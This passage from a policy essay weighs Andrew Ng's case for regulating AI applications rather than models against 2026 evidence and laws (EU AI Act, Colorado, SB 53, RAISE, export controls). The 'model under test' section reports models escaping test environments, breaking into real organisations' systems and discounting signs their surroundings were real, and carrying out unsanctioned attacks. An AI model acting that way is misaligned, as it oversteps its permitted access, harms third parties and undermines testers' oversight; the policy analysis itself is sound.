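So far the evidence for faster attacks is stronger than the evidence for faster repairs. In April, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That figure is weak evidence against Ng, since the search had lasted only weeks and Anthropic had people check the most serious reports before sending them on. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports a more worrying finding, that the model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours instead of weeks. Defenders who install patches at their old pace are therefore worse off, even if maintainers write the patches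 sooner. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that after the December tests, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

None of this refutes Ng's forecast, which has no date. But many hospitals and small firms are as outmatched as the regional bank in his 2023 exception. O'Keefe argued in May 2024 that wide access to a technology can increase risk even when the technology favours defence. The right legal response in the meantime depends on how the harm comes about, and it differs across three situations involving the same model.

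### A criminal breaks into a company

Suppose a criminal uses a model like Mythos, through its developer's online service, to break into a company's network and steal customer records. A rule on use can punish the criminal, as computer-crime laws already do, but only after the theft and only if the police can identify and arrest the thief. The prospect of prison will deter some people, though probably not those who expect never to be caught.

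The company might have prevented the theft by patching its software, and the firm running the AI service might have prevented it by watching for suspicious requests and closing accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring much easier than building safety into a model, since an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account together instead of judging each alone. They proposed requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) goes further and proposes checking who the user is, for example through proof of employment at a research institution, which would supply some of the context that the model lacks.

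Project Glasswing followed this principle imperfectly. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, outsiders gained access to the restricted model.

Ng could accept a legal duty to monitor accounts, because he counts chat services as applications, so his approach works well here. Perault's hammer analogy works less well, because a law aimed only at the attacker would place no duty on the service that could have stopped the attack. Such a law also would not have required Anthropic to limit access to Mythos.

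### The weights are copied abroad

Suppose the developer publishes the model's weights, and a criminal in a country that does not extradite suspects runs a copy on private machines. The crime is the same, but the developer has no account to close and cannot monitor the requests. A use rule still forbids the theft, but it gives the police no way to reach the thief. The rule does not apply to the developer, which has not misused anything. Apart from the victim, only the developer could have prevented this theft, by not publishing the weights.

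Ng's side can reasonably reply that developers in other countries will publish their models anyway. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis, found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The open models were also cheap. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt to hack a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

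Later that month, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was about to publish. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. If foreign developers keep publishing models like this, an American restriction would delay attackers by months rather than years. It would also take useful tools from defenders. Hugging Face used open-weight models to repel OpenAI's models when they got into its systems that July, The Decoder reported.

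But a delay of months is useful if, as Ng says, the aim is to shorten the period when attackers are ahead. The open models also had not caught up on the hardest work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious kind of exploit lets an attacker run any code on the target. The most capable models achieved this for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

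These results do little to settle Ng's horsepower argument, because open-weight models are not necessarily small. Other findings count against relying on compute thresholds. AISI saw models get further when they could use more compute during the attack, which a threshold for training compute does not count. The later version of Mythos Preview also succeeded twice as often as the first, so a regulator would have to test a model more than once to know what it can do.

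### A model under test

In both of those situations, somebody chose to commit a crime. But in 2026, several models entered other people's computer systems during their developers' tests, though nobody had meant them to.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that the company searched its records after OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, and later a fourth. In all four, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. The models discounted evidence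 that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

AISI, a government tester, had a similar problem. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

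Under a rule that regulates use, no one is obviously at fault here. The testers asked for an attack on a simulated target, and computer-crime laws generally require intent to break in. The victims might sue for negligence, but they would first have to know what happened. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that the organisations in the first three cases had not themselves detected the intrusions. In practice, liability would depend on whether the developer chose to report the intrusions.

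In Anthropic's four cases, the developer and the outside firm that built the tests were best placed to prevent the harm, because they could have checked that the environment was sealed. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepted that its operational security had failed, along with the models' alignment, and described changes it was making voluntarily. It is unclear whether better models will solve the problem. Anthropic found that its newer models behave this way less often, though still at rates that concerned it, while AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

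Ng described a model under test as "essentially a piece of math", which now looks wrong for a model that can operate a computer. He could answer that a hacking test is an application, because the testers have given the model tools and a particular purpose. But then "regulate applications" would allow rules on what developers do in their own labs, and he and LeCun wanted governments to leave that kind of research alone.

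Ng's exception for DNA research offers a better solution. He refused to extend it to AI only because he saw no realistic prospect of an "escape". The 2026 incidents were escapes, although they were minor compared with an epidemic and Anthropic's began with an ordinary configuration mistake. By his own reasoning, he should therefore accept some containment requirements for tests of this kind.

### Huang's sealed laboratory

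Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, comes close to proposing such a duty. At a meeting hosted by King Charles on 17 September 2026, he said that AI, unlike social media, is a technology underneath other products, and that lawmakers should regulate the products. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he blamed AI's current security problems on products that "had not been ready for release". He wanted companies to test products strictly in sealed laboratories before release, as they would a car or an aircraft engine, and to delay any that were not safe enough. In an interview days later, he called safety mainly an engineering problem and said companies should answer to existing laws before legislators write new ones (Hong, 2026, *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'*).

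Huang's advice to engineers creates no legal duty. If a law required it, the duty would fall on the developer before the product had any customers, and for a general-purpose model it would apply whatever customers later did with the model. That would be a *developer rule*, a legal duty covering how a company that builds frontier models manages risk. Huang's advice is close to SB 1047's testing requirement, except that he would let the company decide whether to release the model.

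His aircraft engine is also an odd example for someone who wants to regulate only finished products, because American regulators certify engines separately from the aircraft that use them. McDermid and colleagues mention one reason for concern about the engine itself, which is that it can break apart and cut the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines. Ng could reply that an aircraft engine has only one purpose and so counts as an application, but he could not say the same of a general-purpose model.

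Existing law does not clearly require developers to test models in isolation. Negligence law might make a developer pay if careless testing injured someone, but it sets no standard in advance for how to isolate a model or when to tell the victims. Such a standard would be hard to write because engineers have to build the test environment before they know how secure it needs to be. PBS quoted Anthropic's explanation that safety testing comes before release because the company does not yet know what a model can do.

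## Laws since the veto: rules for uses, for models and for developers

Since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, lawmakers have tried to regulate both uses of AI and models, and they have had more trouble regulating uses. The European Union has postponed its main rules for uses, and Colorado repealed one of its own before it took effect. But the EU has begun enforcing rules for models, and three American states have adopted rules for the companies that develop them. Ng's argument implies that rules about uses should be easier to write than rules about models, because a legislator can see what a use is for and what might go wrong.

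### Europe regulates both

The EU's AI Act began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission's proposal would have banned some uses and placed most duties on "high-risk" ones, such as deciding who gets a job, a school place or a loan. After ChatGPT's release, negotiators started adding duties for developers of *foundation models*, the general-purpose models that other companies build on. In November 2023, three governments tried to keep those duties light.

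Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) said the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023) reported that Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, used almost the same words as Ng, saying Europe had to "regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top.

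The three governments still wanted to require every model developer to publish a *model card* describing the model's size, intended use and limits, along with the results of bias studies and security testing. There would be no penalties at first. The European Parliament had suggested initially binding only the largest providers, most of them American. The three governments objected that customers might then trust exempt European firms less, so they wanted the same rules for everyone. Their version of "applications, not technology" would have put a small duty on every foundation model developer, including the startups that Ng wants to protect.

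They also unsuccessfully opposed a stricter tier for the most powerful models. The think tank CSIS describes the resulting rules in *Toward a Federal Framework*. Developers of models trained with at least 10²³ operations must write technical documentation and have a copyright policy. At 10²⁵ operations or more, they must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The European Commission's AI Office can move a smaller model into the upper tier, which addresses Newsom's objection that a rule based on size alone would miss small but dangerous models. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 18 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by May 2026.

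The EU AI Act's duties on model developers have applied since 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It can now demand documents, examine models, order corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

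The rules for high-risk uses were due to start on the same day, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. Pinsent Masons gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. Some rules on uses already apply. The Commission can enforce the Act's outright bans, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment added new ones. But a company that uses AI to rank job applicants has until the end of 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules, although developers of very large models must already assess those models' risks.

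Ng would presumably have chosen the opposite order, but the reason for the delay is also awkward for his argument. The Commission had proposed to link the delay to the readiness of technical standards and of the bodies that check compliance, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A regulator may be able to list the hazards of a blender, as Ng says, but the EU had to do the equivalent for hiring, schools, credit and policing at once. The duties on models, by contrast, apply to a few companies, and a single voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. This suggests that rules on uses take longer to get right, not that they are a mistake.

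### Colorado's rule on uses

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 offers a cleaner test because it mainly regulated uses. It applied to AI that helped decide, for example, whether someone got a job, a home, a loan or medical care. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and write impact assessments. S&P Global reported that firms with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the risk assessments. Consumer Reports, the state's trade union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union's Colorado branch supported the act.

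Business groups objected to Colorado's AI act. One critic, who had testified against the bill, wrote in The Colorado Sun (2026) that its vague language left companies unsure whether it covered them and that yearly audits and reports would hurt startups. Chambers' *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI sued on free-speech grounds, arguing that the act would make developers change their models' answers to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the suit. Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026) reports that the legislature had already moved the starting date from February to 30 June 2026, and that on 27 April a federal court blocked enforcement while the case continued. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, and the original never took effect.

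The new act drops the duty of reasonable care and the impact assessments. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) summarises its requirements. From 1 January 2027, developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data they trained it on and what its known limitations are. Deployers must tell people when such a system plays a material part in a decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result can get an explanation within 30 days, correct wrong data and request a human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. The privacy group EPIC objects that many likely users of these systems are exempt and that people cannot sue under the act themselves.

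One provision comes close to the rule Ng wanted for motor makers. In discrimination claims under existing law, a developer is not liable for uses it neither intended nor documented (Morrison Foerster, 2026). This division of responsibility is sensible for a program sold to screen job applicants, since the developer knows what the program is for. But the developer of a general-purpose chatbot could probably protect itself by stating that nobody should use the chatbot for hiring. An employer who used it for hiring anyway would then bear the responsibility, although only the developer could retrain the model.

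The new act's requirements are light, but *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) points out that they apply to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, the US Chamber of Commerce (Crenshaw, 2026) still asks the state for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and complains that officials have not estimated the cost.

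The Chamber's estimates for the 2024 act are not much help. Crenshaw cites a projection that Colorado would lose 40,000 jobs by 2030, and two figures for a similar law nationwide: 92,000 jobs lost from slower AI investment by small businesses, and up to 713,000 from lower productivity. The larger national figure is nearly eight times the smaller, and nobody can check either against actual results because the act was never in operation.

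A better version of the objection involves no forecast. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by the policy analyst Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan, examines HB 1709, a Texas bill that resembled Colorado's first act. The bill required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job or an important service. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. So might an employer who used a chatbot to help write the job description. Rules for frontier developers would cover far fewer businesses, because only five to ten American firms build frontier models.

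Rules on uses can reach far more businesses than rules on model developers, which weakens the case for them as the lighter option. But Colorado's act is broad because any employer or lender can discriminate, and a law for ten AI companies would do little about that. Colorado's second attempt shows that a rule can cover many firms without requiring an impact assessment from each.

### Three states regulate the developer

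California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are rules for developers. They mainly require companies building frontier models to publish a safety framework, which explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them. The companies must also report serious incidents to the state. Governor Newsom signed California's law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026.

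| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From the start of 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but the company must say whether it used one | Optional, but the company must say whether it used one | Compulsory every year from 2028 |
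| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |

These laws require much less than SB 1047 did. None requires a developer to be able to shut a model down. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects that no law in the United States requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A company can therefore comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. ARI also says that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. Illinois's auditors may catch broken promises, but if ARI is right, they will have no outside standard for judging whether a promise was adequate.

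The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, The Paypers reported in November, and the act covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine is thus at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, compared with 3 percent under the EU's rules.

California uses the same revenue threshold, and both states' laws apply only to companies that have also trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The revenue test addresses one of the strongest complaints about SB 1047, that the duties would fall on startups or on research coalitions with nothing to sell. The compute test still has the weakness that Ng identified. In May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10²⁶ operations in Epoch AI's estimates, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. None was from Anthropic, although its Mythos Preview was the model then worrying the White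 House. Either Mythos Preview used less compute than the threshold or, more likely, outsiders couldn't tell how much it had used.

### Why regulate the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute test. They suggest covering any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. A company's spending is easier for legislators to follow than its training methods and changes less quickly.

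Their case against compute thresholds is more precise than Ng's comparison with horsepower. Shortly after the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it has more time to work on a question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Training compute is also hard to define. States could disagree about whether it includes the computing that produced artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restarted halfway through, and developers would have a reason to choose the definition that kept them under the threshold.

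Some dangers also come from a company's practices rather than from any single model. A company might let a foreign government steal the design of a better training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none large enough to be regulated on its own. The escapes during testing in 2026 fit this argument well, since a badly configured test environment is a fault in how a company works.

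Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on uses would often come too late. If a model learns to deceive people, it probably does so in training, and a customer can neither detect the problem nor fix it. They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, because a developer can keep changing a model that runs on its own servers. Carelessness at a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a drug maker's conduct rarely makes a pill more dangerous after it has shipped.

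This argument is difficult for Ng to answer because Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of his premise. They agree that safety often isn't a property of a model but depends on the systems around it. But they conclude that regulation should apply to frontier companies, because those companies build and run many of these systems.

Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two objections to regulating only the developers that spend the most. The first is that a developer might split itself into smaller companies to stay under the spending limit, but courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. The second is that models well behind the frontier may become dangerous too, and the rule would then miss many of the developers building dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this beyond making essential infrastructure harder to attack.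 The problem is no longer remote for hacking, where open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

The venture firm a16z objects to *states* making such rules at all. Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, argues that a patchwork of state laws on model development would slow American companies, especially startups, and help Chinese ones. The revenue test largely removes the concern about startups. State laws do differ, but the differences are manageable so far because a company could follow the strictest version of each duty in the table everywhere. It would report incidents within 72 hours (24 if death or serious injury is imminent), hire an auditor every year and protect whistleblowers. The objection would be stronger if twenty more states passed laws with different definitions.

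President Trump's administration shares a16z's view of state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge these laws in court and proposing to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state laws, but Congress had not passed one when Mythos arrived.

### Control without a statute

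The federal government then began to control models by other means. In the spring of 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reported that officials feared its hacking abilities would spread and that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both new customers and the government. No law gave officials the authority to insist. Ball, who had by then left the administration, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

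Khan (2026) reports in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that on 1 June the White House issued its order on Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. The order, which Ng had found reasonable, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement.

Eleven days later the Commerce Department used its power over exports to require a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, a version of the same model with more safeguards. The rule applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models, and customers did not get them back until 1 July.

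Ng opposed the controls in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (Ng, 2026), while they were still in force. He did not think Anthropic had built "anything like a bomb", and he expected the controls to backfire. When the United States restricted chip sales to China, China put far more effort into making its own chips. Ng predicted that allies would likewise invest in alternatives, including open-source models, now that the United States had cut off their access to AI.

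Ng was nearly as critical of Anthropic, which had barred customers from using Fable 5 to build competing models and had at first secretly weakened the model's answers to people who seemed to be trying. But its limits on help with hacking and bioweapons seemed "well justified" to him. He therefore accepts restrictions built into a model before anyone has misused it, at least when the developer chooses them.

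Ng's case against regulating models is stronger for the export controls than for any of the state laws, because the controls took no account of what people wanted to do with the models. They required a licence for a French accountant tidying a spreadsheet but not for an American planning a cyberattack.

Yet the controls are also an argument against having no rules for models. OpenAI, too, limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and an October analysis in Lawfare called the overall result a licensing system in practice. In August, ARI (2026) wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Three months later, the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information.

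Transformer blamed legislators for not acting sooner. That may be too simple, because a president with broad export powers could have used them whatever Congress had done, and laws like SB 53 don't cover blocking a release. But Anthropic had to negotiate because no statute covered its situation. A statute could at least have specified what makes a model too dangerous to release, how long the government has to decide, and how a developer can appeal.

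### How far a16z has moved

In December 2025, a16z published its own plan for a national law. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* still begins with punishing harmful uses, but it also accepts two measures aimed at models. Developers of powerful base models would disclose who built the model, when they released it, what period its training data covers, which languages it supports, what it is for and its terms of use. A federal office might also test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with chemical or biological attacks or evading human control.

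This is a smaller change than it looks. Perault had already written in February 2025 that Congress should make any laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. Under a16z's roadmap, Congress would likewise lead on model development, while states would police harmful uses. The disclosures are also limited, omitting the security testing results that France, Germany and Italy had wanted on every model card two years earlier, when those governments were arguing against regulating the technology.

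Government testing is the larger concession, similar to Ng's support for voluntary sharing, but the roadmap doesn't require anyone to act on the results. It says that policy should follow the evidence, but not what should happen to a model that turns out to be dangerous. It had already concluded that AI adds no new hacking risk overall, because AI helps attackers and defenders alike. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview four months later, and how quickly it could exploit new flaws is the kind of evidence that should reopen the question.
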